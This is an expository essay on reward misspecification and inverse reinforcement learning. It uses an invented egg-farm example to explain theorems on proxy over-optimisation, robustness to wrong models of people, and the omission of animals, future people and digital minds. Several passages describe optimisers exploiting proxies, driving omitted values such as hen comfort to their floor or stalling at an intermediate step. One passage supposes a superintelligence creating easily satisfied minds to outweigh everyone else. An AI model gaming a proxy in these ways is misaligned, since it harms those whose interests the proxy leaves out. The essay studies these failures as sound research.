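Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, and their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. For any level of utility, however terrible, fully optimising the proxy leaves the human at that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every continuous, strictly increasing proxy exactly when, for each level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing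 returns in every attribute can produce this condition. For example, giving up comfort for eggs may be worthwhile at first but becomes steadily less so.

In an invented example, let x be egg output and c the hens' comfort, both measured from some ordinary level, with x + c ≤ 2. The human's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−c), so each further unit of either adds less than the one before. The robot's proxy for this utility is x alone.

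| Eggs (x) | Comfort (c) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.74 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.14 |
| 3 | −1 | −2.77 |
| 5 | −3 | −20.09 |
| 7 | −5 | −148.41 |

The first step is an improvement, so a company that judged the robot by its early results would be pleased with it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a content recommender. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the recommender's proxy includes only the first two. Utility rises, levels off and then falls, and choosing a different pair of attributes doesn't prevent the eventual loss. The theorem still applies when the proxy is learned from data instead of written by hand. It covers the egg company's 0.2x because that is a continuous, strictly increasing function of output.

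The result depends on its assumptions, and some of them will be false on a real farm. If comfort in the table could not fall below zero, the robot would stop at a utility of −1.14, exactly where it started. If stressed hens laid fewer eggs, cutting comfort would not always free resources for producing more, and the argument that the robot drives comfort to its floor would fail. The result also depends on diminishing returns, because if utility were x + c, trading comfort for eggs would leave it at 2 forever. A robot that stops early may also do more good than harm. But a floor on comfort is less reassuring for animals than it looks, because even if one hen can probably suffer only so much, a company can keep adding hens, so total suffering has no obvious limit.

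Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the proxy matches the human's utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is a gain in the human's utility. Alternatively, the human can keep revising the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the current margin. This works as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough between revisions and never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something in return. Without that last condition, switching the robot off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

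Both remedies rely on knowledge that the egg company may not have. The human in the model knows what she values and merely can't write all of it down. If nobody at the company has thought about the comfort of hens, nobody will add it to the proxy or tell the robot not to change it.

A proxy can also fail under optimisation even when it includes the right goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy adds only a small reward for reaching an intermediate step. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn the goal's large reward again. Staying at the intermediate step therefore gives a higher average proxy reward, so an agent that maximises this average never leaves. A learner that infers that the woman with the 100-day project enjoys boring tasks makes a similar mistake by treating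 her means as her end.

### A loss that more data need not remove

Lee and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every learner, including those that can choose policies no function in the class would recommend. They study contextual bandits, where the learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward, with no later consequences. The learner has N past records to learn from, and unlike the data in IRL, these include noisy measurements of the rewards.

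Regret is the reward lost by not acting as well as possible. For any learner, Lee and colleagues construct a problem and a true reward for which the expected regret is at least

(1/48) × [√(Cε) + R√(C log₂|F| / N)].

Here ε is the mean squared gap between the true reward and the best function in the class F, and |F| is the number of functions in the class. R is the largest possible reward, and C is larger when the past records rarely include the actions that matter. The second term shrinks as the number of records N grows, but the first does not contain N, so more records do not reduce it.

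With R = 1, C = 2, ε = 0.01 and 1,024 functions in the class, the first term contributes about 0.003. The second contributes 0.0009 at 10,000 records and 0.00009 at a million. These losses are small. The theorem applies only when ε is at most R²/(32C), which limits the loss guaranteed by the first term to about 0.4% of the maximum reward. Actual losses can be far larger, as they are in the intensive barns, but this theorem does not establish that.

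The bound is also weaker than the claim that infinite data won't help, because the number of situations in Lee and colleagues' construction can grow with the number of records. In this example, it can reach about 4,300 at 10,000 records and 430,000 at a million. If a company has a fixed set of sites and tries every plan at each, a learner free to choose any policy could eventually find the best plan for each site from the measured rewards, without relying on the class. The loss persists when new situations keep appearing and the learner must generalise to them through functions that leave something out. An IRL system has no measured rewards, so the bound does not apply to it directly, and guarantees for IRL need separate proofs.

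## Do the robustness theorems for inverse reinforcement learning cover omitted features?

Mostly they do not. The theorems establish which false assumptions IRL can still work under, but nearly all of them concern assumptions about how people act, and they require the true reward function to be one that the learner can output. One result does help a learner that lacks a feature, but only while its environment stays the same.

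### What a robustness theorem promises

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a world with finitely many states and actions. A transition function τ gives the probability of each next state after each action. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function can assign any number to any combination of state, action and next state.

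Suppose each site on the egg farm has one barn, which its manager replaces every year. The state is the barn now on the site, and the manager can order cages or an aviary. The year's reward depends on the barn delivered. By the managers' true values (output minus cost minus suffering), cages are worth 1 and an aviary 3.

Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models. Under the optimality model, people take only the actions with the highest long-run value. The Boltzmann model is Ramachandran and Amir's exponential rule, e^(βQ). Skalse and Abate call β the temperature, and it is higher for people who choose more consistently. Under the causal-entropy model, people maximise their total reward plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of their choices. They therefore tend to avoid plans that a single slip would ruin, such as taking a fast train journey with tight connections instead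 of a slower direct train.

Skalse and Abate count an inference as successful if the learned function and the true one have the same policy order, meaning that they rank every possible policy in the same way. They prove that two functions have the same policy order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
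- Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward. It also allows any change to the reward for a next state that never follows that action.
- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state any number you like. Along any path the added terms cancel, apart from −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can affect.

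As before, g is the rule that really turns people's rewards into behaviour, and f is the rule that the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R\*) and settles on some function R with f(R) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ have the same policy order.
2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
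3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ have the same policy order.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition guarantees that any reward function that fits the behaviour ranks policies correctly. The third requires that the learner would have succeeded if its model had been right, which rules out cases where two errors cancel. The fourth ensures that there is an error to be robust to. The second condition matters most for omitted features. It requires that some reward function always explain people's behaviour under the learner's model. Without it, there might be no such function, and the definition doesn't specify what the learner would then conclude.

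### Which errors about people are harmless?

Suppose the managers choose more consistently than the learner assumes, with a β of 2 instead of 1. They buy aviaries 98% of the time instead of 88%, so the learner concludes that an aviary is worth 4 points more than cages, when the true difference is 2. The learner overestimates the advantage but still ranks every policy correctly.

Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates when the learned reward must preserve the order of policies. Their proof uses a lemma that if f passes the third condition, it tolerates only rules g that are equivalent to changing the reward in an order-preserving way and then applying f. Of the order-preserving changes, shaping and redistribution have no effect on Boltzmann behaviour. Only scaling does, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. For the same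 reason, the causal-entropy model tolerates only a wrong α.

The theorem allows people with different values to have different temperatures, but each person must have a single temperature for all of their choices. So it does not cover a manager who chooses carefully at large sites and carelessly at small ones.

The Boltzmann model works for a much wider range of behavior if the learner only has to find the best policies, not rank the rest. It then works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. If the managers buy aviaries more often than cages, the learner will infer that aviaries are better, whether the managers buy aviaries 60% or 99% of the time.

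The optimality model is not robust to any errors, even for this easier goal. A learner that uses it treats every action the managers ever take as optimal, so when they buy cages 12% of the time, it concludes that cages and aviaries are equally good.

### Small errors that ruin the inference

The discount rate and the transition function also have to be right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate proved that even a slight error in either can give the learned reward function the wrong optimal policies. They wrote that the learned function would presumably still be similar to the true one if the error was small, but left that question for later work.

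*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a STARC metric to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Subtracting one from the other would not work, because doubling every reward makes a large numerical difference but no practical one. The metric first standardises each reward function. It takes all the functions that differ from the original only by shaping and redistribution, picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, and scales it to length one. The distance between two reward functions is half the straight-line distance between their standardised versions. It is 0 when they rank policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two reward functions are close on this measure exactly when optimising one in place of the other can lose only a small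 share of the achievable reward.

The earlier guess was wrong. If the discount rate or the transition function is off by any amount, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

Potential shaping explains why an error in the discount rate is so damaging. Suppose the managers discount at 0.95, and compare their true values with a second set that differs from them by shaping, where Φ is 1,000 for a barn with cages and 0 for an aviary. At 0.95 the added terms cancel, so both sets of values produce the same behaviour. If the company plans at 0.94 instead, the terms no longer cancel, because

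0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.94Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless at 0.94, but the rest is a real bonus of 10 points for every year with cages, which outweighs the aviary's true advantage of 2. So at 0.94 aviaries are better under the true values and cages are better under the second set, but we cannot tell from the managers' behaviour which set they have. With larger values of Φ, positive in one set and negative in the other, two such sets can come as close as you like to ranking policies in opposite orders. A learner that returns the same answer for both must then be about 0.5 or more away from one of them.

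Small errors in the observed behaviour can do similar damage. Skalse and Abate prove that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, a small error in the policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. For example, suppose the aviary's true advantage is 0.02 points, so the managers buy it 50.5% of the time. If a recording error changes this to 49.5%, the inferred reward is 0.02 points higher for cages, which reverses the order of the policies. Excluding reward functions with small numbers does not help, because adding 100 points to both plans changes neither the behaviour nor the ranking.

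Managers who are nearly indifferent lose little if the company gets their preference backwards, but a learner cannot tell them from careless managers, who would lose more. Managers with a temperature of 0.01 and the full 2-point advantage would also buy aviaries 50.5% of the time.

These theorems describe worst cases, and ordinary cases can be better. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

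### Fewer reward functions, and a stronger assumption

A bonus of 1,000 points for owning cages looks artificial, and a designer could exclude it. A smaller hypothesis class leaves fewer functions for the learner to confuse. Skalse and Abate give two examples. If rewards depend only on the state and action, not the next state, no two functions in the class differ by redistribution alone. If only one transition earns a reward, no two functions differ by shaping. In classes like these, a model may be robust to some errors in the transition function or the discount rate.

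An appendix to their paper examines how the other results change when the class of reward functions is smaller. It replaces "all reward functions" in each definition with "all reward functions in the smaller class". Theorem 82 states that a model that is robust to some error in the full set is also robust to it in any smaller class, unless the error no longer has any effect there. The main guarantee carries over because, if every pair of functions in the full set satisfies the first condition, so does every pair in the smaller class.

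However, both rewards in the pair must be in the smaller class, and one of them is the true reward, so the theorem still assumes realizability. The earlier *Misspecification* paper mentions reward functions linear in some features as a typical restriction, so the theorem applies to the kind of learner that Abbeel and Ng describe. But for the egg company, it would assume that the managers care only about output and cost.

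The second condition can also fail in a smaller class, although the proof of Theorem 82 treats it as carrying over automatically. Suppose the class contains only the true reward function, with no scaled versions of it, and the learner assumes that β is 1 when it is actually 2. The managers buy aviaries 98% of the time, but with β set to 1 the true function predicts 88%, so no function in the class reproduces their behaviour. In the full set, this error about β was harmless because the learner could double every reward. A learner that can scale all of its weights together avoids this particular problem.

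Designers therefore face a trade-off. Every function they remove to reduce ambiguity might be one that depends on something important.

### What follows when hen suffering is missing

Skalse and Abate's guarantees assume that the learner's class of reward functions contains the true reward, but their theorems have some consequences for a learner whose class omits it. The argument below combines their results but is not one of their theorems.

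Suppose first that the state records what matters, as it does on the farm, where the state is the type of barn and each type has its own level of suffering. The true reward is then in Skalse and Abate's full set of functions, even though the learner can't output it. Suppose also that the managers follow the Boltzmann rule and that some function the learner can output reproduces their behaviour exactly. That function and the true reward are both in the full set and produce the same Boltzmann policy, so they can differ only by shaping and redistribution and must have the same policy order. If the learner also has the temperature wrong, they may differ by scaling too, which also preserves the policy order.

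The strange function from the previous section, which puts a weight of 1 on output and 3 on cost, is an example:

| Barn | Output | Cost | Suffering | True value | Learned value | Learned − true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cages | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 22 | 21 |
| Aviary | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 24 | 21 |
| Costly cages | 10 | 8 | 5 | −3 | 34 | 37 |

The learned value is 21 points too high for both of the barns that managers can order. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change the ranking, so the company can safely use this function to choose between those two barns. The company will buy aviaries, as managers who care about hens would want, even though the function represents the managers as liking to spend money.

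Now suppose that some old sites started out with costly cages, but no order used to deliver them. The supplier then changes its range, and an order for cages begins to bring the costly kind. This changes the transition function but not the states or actions. The learned function now gives cages the higher value, 34 to 24, while their true value is lower, −3 to 3. The 37-point error existed before the change, but no behaviour could reveal it because it concerned a delivery that never happened.

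Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee safe transfer to a different transition function or discount rate, however slight the difference. This also applies to learners with no missing features. Such learners can, however, reduce the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several environments, a result from Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that Skalse and Abate note.

For the egg company, data from both environments make the explanation stranger. When cages are costly, the managers buy the aviary 99.8% of the time, which implies an advantage of 6 points. The learner can match both this and the earlier 2-point advantage with weights of −3 on output and −1 on cost. These weights imply that the managers dislike eggs, yet they fit all the managers' behaviour perfectly.

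Each independent comparison between barns puts one more condition on the weights, and two weights can generally satisfy only two conditions. The exact fit that protects the ranking is therefore easiest to find when the data cover few kinds of choice. A learner with a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state can always fit the data, but its numbers for familiar barns give no information about the value of an unfamiliar one.

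When an exact fit is impossible, as it is when the managers choose between two aviaries that differ only in suffering, Skalse and Abate's second condition fails in the learner's class. Their theorems then guarantee nothing about what the learner will infer. It will still return the closest fit, which White and Berk studied, but a small difference in behaviour can go with a large difference in reward, as it did with the nearly indifferent managers.

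In the remaining case, the state does not record suffering at all. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows the states and actions, because a policy is defined in terms of them. Even the full set of reward functions over those states and actions therefore does not contain the true reward.

A one-off decision about ventilation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose managers can see how the hens are doing, but the company's records do not distinguish between aviaries. Better ventilation gains 10 points after costs in the 30% of aviaries where the hens are struggling, and loses 1 point in the other 70%. Managers who follow the Boltzmann rule with a β of 1 install it almost every time in the first group and 27% of the time in the second, or 49% of the time overall. Even with unlimited data, the right behavioural model and complete freedom to assign rewards to the recorded states, the learner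 infers from this rate that never installing ventilation is slightly better than always installing it. Always installing it is actually better by an average of 2.3 points per aviary.

### When the learner is wrong about people's options

A learner can also be wrong about what people had to choose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she prefers flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

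A similar mistake could make a learner treat evidence of concern for hens as evidence of indifference. Suppose a manager can buy only ordinary cages, with the figures above, or crowded ones with an output of 11, a cost of 4 and suffering of 8. He buys the ordinary cages. A learner that can represent suffering and knows his options should roughly triple the odds that he cares about it, because he gave up profit to spare the hens. If the learner wrongly believes that he turned down an aviary, it divides those odds by about 7.4 instead.

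Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations. A simulated person demonstrated the best available path through one of four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. The robot then inferred how much the person minded lava and delay, using either the right set of possible paths or a wrong one. The researchers ran 24 cases for each of five classes of error. In every class the median loss from using the wrong set was zero, because the robot usually ended up with an equally good path. But some losses were severe. The worst occurred when the person's set and the robot's set each contained options the other lacked, and only the robot's contained the best one, as in the example of the manager who supposedly turned down an aviary.

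In another test, the person wrongly assumed that every path had to end at the goal, so she never considered one that avoided the lava altogether. This mistake about her options lowered the robot's reward by 0.666 points, in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2.

Some errors cancel on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss, measured against a robot that knows the right set, is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely to occur one way round as the other. Under these conditions, swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. The errors may not cancel if they lean one way, for instance because managers routinely overlook the same kind of barn.

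None of this tests for omitted features, because the robot's prior always includes the true reward. The remedies also differ. Giving the learner the right list of options in the cage example reverses its inference, but no list will help a learner that has no feature for suffering. The robot can also detect a wrong list when a person chooses something it thought was unavailable, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on a safe policy. It can't detect a missing feature this way under the Boltzmann model, which gives every available choice some probability.

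### When the model of people is wrong

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also studied how errors in the model of human behaviour affect the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate criticise this work on three grounds while arguing for their own approach. First, it measures error by the numerical difference between reward functions, which can be large even when the functions agree on every ranking. Second, it assumes that a single reward function fits the data best. Third, many of its results require strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the fit must get worse at a minimum rate in every direction away from the best answer, and Hong and colleagues leave open whether this usually holds.

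Even so, the egg farm shows why the second and third assumptions matter. Many different weights on output and cost fit the original purchases equally well, so no single set of weights is best. Adding a feature for suffering would not change this, because until the managers face choices that separate suffering from output and cost, the learner can change the weight on suffering, adjust the other two to compensate, and fit the data just as well.

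Learning the model of people from data does not remove the difficulty. As Skalse and Abate report, Armstrong and Mindermann studied learners that infer a person's rewards and decision-making together from a single stream of behaviour. If such a learner is biased towards explanations that are simple overall, some of the explanations available to it will always be degenerate and fail to solve the problem. Shah and colleagues tried learning rewards and decision-making in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

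### Copying behaviour instead of inferring values

If the company only wants to do what its managers already do, it can copy their behaviour without working out what they value. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot copy an expert perfectly, such as a self-driving car that may not recognise the hand gestures a human driver responds to at a junction.

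Espinosa-Dice and colleagues formulate IRL as a game in which the learner looks for the policy whose worst shortfall from the expert, across all the reward functions in a class, is as small as possible. This protects the expert's real goals only if the true reward is in the class, which they assume. If the class contains only functions of output and cost, a policy that matches the managers on both has no shortfall, regardless of how the hens fare.

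But they also give an algorithm, STILE, that compares behaviour directly. It needs to know the transition function. From a finite list of policies, it picks the one whose frequencies of states and actions come closest to the expert's. With high probability, the shortfall from the expert is at most

3/(1 − γ) × (the smallest mismatch achievable by any policy on the list),

plus a term that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. At a discount rate of 0.95 the multiplier is 60, so a mismatch of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 0.6, or 3% of the highest possible total of 20.

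Because the mismatch does not depend on any reward function, the bound holds for every reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the states and actions. That includes a reward that counts hen suffering, as long as the states record the suffering. If the managers buy aviaries 88% of the time, a company that copies them closely will treat its hens about as well as they do, even without a feature for suffering.

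A company that copies its managers' behaviour cannot do better than they do, and it also copies any indifference they have towards the hens. The copied behaviour also does not show what to do when the supplier changes its range, which is the kind of situation where the company would want to know the managers' reasons.

| Result | Assumption varied | Does it cover omitted features? |
|---|---|---|
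| Skalse and Abate: a wrong temperature preserves the policy order | How consistently people choose | Only if the state records the feature, an allowed function reproduces the behaviour exactly, and the environment stays the same |
| Skalse and Abate: any error in the discount rate or transition function can ruin the inference | How people discount, or how the world responds to actions | No; there is no guarantee even when nothing is missing |
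| *Quantifying the Sensitivity*: small changes in policy can hide large changes in reward | The observed behaviour | No; there is no guarantee even when nothing is missing |
| Skalse and Abate: robustness carries over to smaller classes (Theorem 82) | Which reward functions are possible | No; the true reward must be in the smaller class |
| Freedman and colleagues: errors about options cancel on average under symmetry | What people had to choose from | No; the prior includes the true reward |
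| Hong, Bhatia and Dragan: sensitivity to wrong human models | How people turn rewards into behaviour | No; they vary the model of people, not the list of features |
| Espinosa-Dice and colleagues: IRL as a game | Which policies the learner can carry out | No; the true reward must be in the class |
| Espinosa-Dice and colleagues: the STILE bound on copying | Which policies the learner can carry out | Yes, if the state records the feature, but only up to the demonstrators' own standard |

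## How do animals, future people and possible digital minds drop out of a reward function?

A reward learner's decisions can affect a hen, a person born in 2126 and perhaps one day a conscious computer program, but none of them makes the choices it learns values from. Their interests can drop out because the state doesn't record their condition, because no feature measures their welfare, because they supply no evidence of their own, or because they count only as much as people happen to care about them. Fixing one of these problems usually doesn't fix the next.

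### From the barn to the reward function

Suppose the egg company's engineers put microphones in the barns and log the hens' distress calls. The recorded states now differ when the hens are miserable. That alone would help a system that copies the managers' behaviour, but a system that scores only eggs and money would ignore the log.

The engineers then add a feature, distress calls per hour, which tracks suffering only if suffering hens call out. The company could improve its score by buying a quieter breed, even if those hens suffered just as much.

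The new feature also needs a weight, and the learner estimates weights from what the managers do. Stuart Russell builds this restriction into his proposal for safe AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which describes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine can be very unsure how much people care about hens, but its uncertainty doesn't extend to what hens want, because that is not part of its objective.

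The hens' own choices might supply evidence. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (Ziesche, 2023) extends value alignment to animals, which means extracting their values, aggregating them and instilling them in AI systems. A researcher might let hens choose between two pens. But the learner would then need a behavioural model for hens, because a hen that prefers the pen with the feeder may just be hungry. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have known little but misfortune may become reconciled to it. A hen raised in a cage might choose the cage for a similar reason.

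Even perfect data on hens would produce a second reward function, separate from the managers', with no way to weigh one against the other. Russell lists combining several people's preferences as one of the open questions for his approach, even though people, unlike hens, can negotiate with each other.

If the company relies on its managers' sympathy instead, the hens' suffering counts only as much as the managers care about it. In the original comparison, the aviary scores 3 and cages score 1 when suffering has a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.5 both plans score 3.5, and below that cages score higher. Managers who care about hens, but less than half as much as they should, will teach the system to choose cages.

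Future people and digital minds drop out for different reasons. A planning system can forecast how polluted the groundwater will be in 2126 and how many people will drink it, but nobody can observe those people's choices. Engineers can record a computer program's internal state completely, unlike a hen's, but they don't know which of the recorded numbers, if any, amount to welfare. The program may also talk fluently about what it wants, though this is weak evidence because training shapes what it says. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that steering models along an internal "consciousness direction" made them claim to be conscious.

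### Probability, weight and headcount

Cost is an easy feature to add. Accountants measure it, nobody doubts that it exists, and the managers' purchases show how much it matters to them. To add a class of possible moral patients, a designer needs three numbers: the probability p that they are sentient (able to have good or bad experiences), the weight w of a bad day for one of them compared with a bad day for a person, and the headcount n. If a reform spares each of them one bad day, its expected benefit, in human bad days, is

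p × w × n.

Suppose the company is considering reforms that would each cost people the equivalent of 1,000 bad days. All the figures here are invented.

| Who is spared a bad day | p | w | n | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens, weighted equally with people | 0.9 | 1 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Hens, weighted by number of neurons | 0.9 | 0.0025 | 100,000 | 225 |
| Insect larvae raised as hen feed | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 billion | 10,000 |
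| Running copies of a planning program | 0.01 | 1 | 10 million | 100,000 |

The reform for hens is either clearly worthwhile or a waste, depending on the weight given to hens. The largest benefit in the table goes to programs that the designer is 99% sure feel nothing. That could be a reason to worry about the programs' welfare or a reason to distrust the sum.

The large number of larvae doesn't reduce the doubt about whether they are sentient. If the larvae can't feel, none of the billion can, so the reform for them has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of doing as much good as sparing people 100,000 bad days.

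Averaging over the disputed weights doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on the unit. Suppose the designer gives even odds to the two weights for hens. Measured in human bad days, the average weight is about 0.5, the benefit is about 45,000, and the reform goes ahead. With the same beliefs, she could instead fix the value of a hen's bad day at 1 and be unsure whether a person's is worth 1 or 400. The average is then 200.5, the cost to people is 200,500, the benefit to hens is 90,000, and she rejects the reform.

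The evidence for each number is contested. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* lists possible goals, from broad principles to detailed ones, and predicts that readers will be less certain about the more specific ones. One of the specific goals rests on two assumptions, that capacity for wellbeing rises in proportion to the number of neurons and that a minute of excruciating pain is as bad as 100 hours of annoying pain, a ratio of 6,000 to 1. A reward function has to contain some figure for this ratio, even though few people would be confident in that one.

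Experts disagree about whether p, for a digital mind, should be the probability that it has subjective experience. Some respondents to the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) think welfare depends instead on having real goals or desires. The Digital Consciousness Model, a 2026 report that Adrià Moret wrote with Derek Shiller and others, combines evidence across leading theories of consciousness. It finds that the evidence weighs against 2024 language models being conscious, but not decisively.

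The managers' choices reveal at most the product of p and w, so more data on them would not determine either number separately. A manager who thinks larvae probably feel nothing, but would matter a great deal if they did, may buy the same feed as one who is sure they feel pain but cares little about it. If biologists then proved that larvae suffer, the first manager would change his order and the second would not. A learner that had seen only their past orders could not predict this difference.

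An AI system might also be able to change the number of beings whose wishes count. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), considers a superintelligent AI that tries to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts. It could create vast numbers of digital minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy, and their wishes would outweigh everyone else's. Moret proposes counting only the beings that exist when the AI decides, and adding others once they come into existence. He expects the existing beings to foresee the danger and not want such minds created. But until future people are born, only the concern of those already alive protects them, and an aquifer poisoned before their birth may be beyond repair.

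### Is human concern enough?

People already care about animals and their own grandchildren, so a learner that captured human preferences correctly would capture that concern too. Moret reports that Russell has argued this about animals. Russell adds that a less short-sighted machine might act on people's concern for animals better than they do, and that it is hard to justify building one that gives animals more weight than humans do. Gabriel notes that aligning AI with present preferences can also protect future people, if the present generation cares about them or has a stake in their welfare.

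The most ambitious version of this idea is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, to the extent that those wishes agreed. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why he would not include the wishes of other mammals. He argues that if mammals deserve concern, people with better judgment will recognise it, whereas building in mammals' wishes from the start could make a mistake permanent. Mammals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange, and one can care about a squirrel's welfare without wanting squirrels to help decide the future. Finally, people who don't care about animals could fairly object if the programmers sided with those who do.

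Yudkowsky doesn't expect animals to lose out, because the scheme would weigh how strongly people want things. Suppose that 95 people would each gain 0.1 from a world that is cruel to animals and five would each lose 10. The five would prevail, because their total loss of 50 outweighs the others' total gain of 9.5. He has in mind a future with superintelligence, in which few people would gain much from hurting animals. In today's egg market, cheap eggs might be worth 1 to each of the 95, and their total gain of 95 would then outweigh the loss of 50.

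It is also unclear who gave the designers the authority to set w. Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to identify the true morality and program it in. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, warn that an AI with hidden moral assumptions can slide into paternalism. *AI for One Welfare* (2025), which discusses software that assesses farm animals' welfare, points out that societies don't agree about the use of animals. Engineers who set w to 1 would have trouble defending their system to the farmers, shoppers and legislators it overruled.

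Giving digital minds rights or legal personhood could also make it harder to hold people responsible for what those systems do. If software were a legal person, the company that owned it might try to blame it for any harm. And a company that owned ten million copies of such a system could claim to speak for all of them.

The objection about authority is strong against any particular weight, but it also applies to a weight of zero. Moret argues that designers cannot leave it to the AI to work out whose interests count, how to identify them and how to combine them. Consulting only humans already answers the first question. He compares it with consulting only men, or only the head of the laboratory. Men might, on reflection, give women's interests equal weight, but nobody would want to rely on that. Yudkowsky himself would include young children and people who have never heard of AI, because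 ignoring the powerless would be unfair. His main reason for treating animals differently is that they don't sponsor the project and can't withdraw their support or get angry about it. That may explain why a political bargain would leave animals out, but it doesn't show that their suffering matters less.

Indirect concern also has gaps that its defenders recognise. Gabriel thinks it weakens as future people become more distant, and prefers to base concern for them on their value in their own right. If people cared half as much about each 30-year generation as about the one before, someone born 300 years from now would count for 1/1,024 as much as someone born today. *Speciesist bias in AI* (Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, 2022) describes an older kind of indirect concern, Kant's view that cruelty to animals is wrong because it dulls our compassion for people. On that view, cruelty in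 a fully automated barn would be nearly blameless, because no people would be there to lose their compassion.

Yudkowsky worries about artificial people in particular. He imagines a case in which 90% of humanity, even after reflection, would be happy to own artificial people and hurt them. He suggests letting those who contributed to the project veto the result. If they did, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of anyone's extrapolated will that would not care about others if given unchecked power. In that case, at least, he does not trust humanity's collective preferences to protect everyone who matters.

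The worry about blame comes from legal rights and personhood, but a reward function can count suffering without granting either. For example, it can lower a plan's score for causing hens pain even though hens can't sign contracts or stand trial.

Moret describes several dangers of counting other beings directly. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and misread their suffering. A single sign error could make it maximise the opposite of what everyone wants. Pushing for the wider proposal could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. He concludes that the proposal would be better if it worked, but that it is unclear whether anyone should try to implement it.

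### A basic standard for animals

Tse, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue that efforts to make AI follow human intentions, preferences or values largely disregard non-human animals, the vast majority of existing moral patients. *Inducing language models* summarises their argument as saying that three leading methods leave animals out. These methods are training on human ratings (RLHF), training a model to criticise its own answers against written principles (constitutional AI), and training it to reason about written safety rules (deliberative alignment). The last two use written text, so a company could include animals by adding a sentence. Animal Ethics, in *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings*, calls the exclusion normative, not technical. That is right about the decision to leave animals out, but someone would still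 have to measure how the animals are faring.

Work on AI ethics rarely mentions animals. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, found no discussion of them in 77 courses on AI or computer ethics. Seven of more than 200 papers and books discussed animals, and so did one of 72 statements of principles, which came from the Serbian government. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, find that many guidelines mention only the "environment". An environmental feature would favour a cage barn over an aviary if the barn needed less land and heating, even though it would be worse for the hens. The European Union's AI Act does not mention animals, but the voluntary code of practice that followed in 2025 lists risks to "non-human welfare" as an example of what companies should look for. Hagendorff and colleagues note that checks for unfair bias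 protect attributes such as race, gender and disability, but never species. Language models tend to devalue farmed animals, according to *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* (2026).

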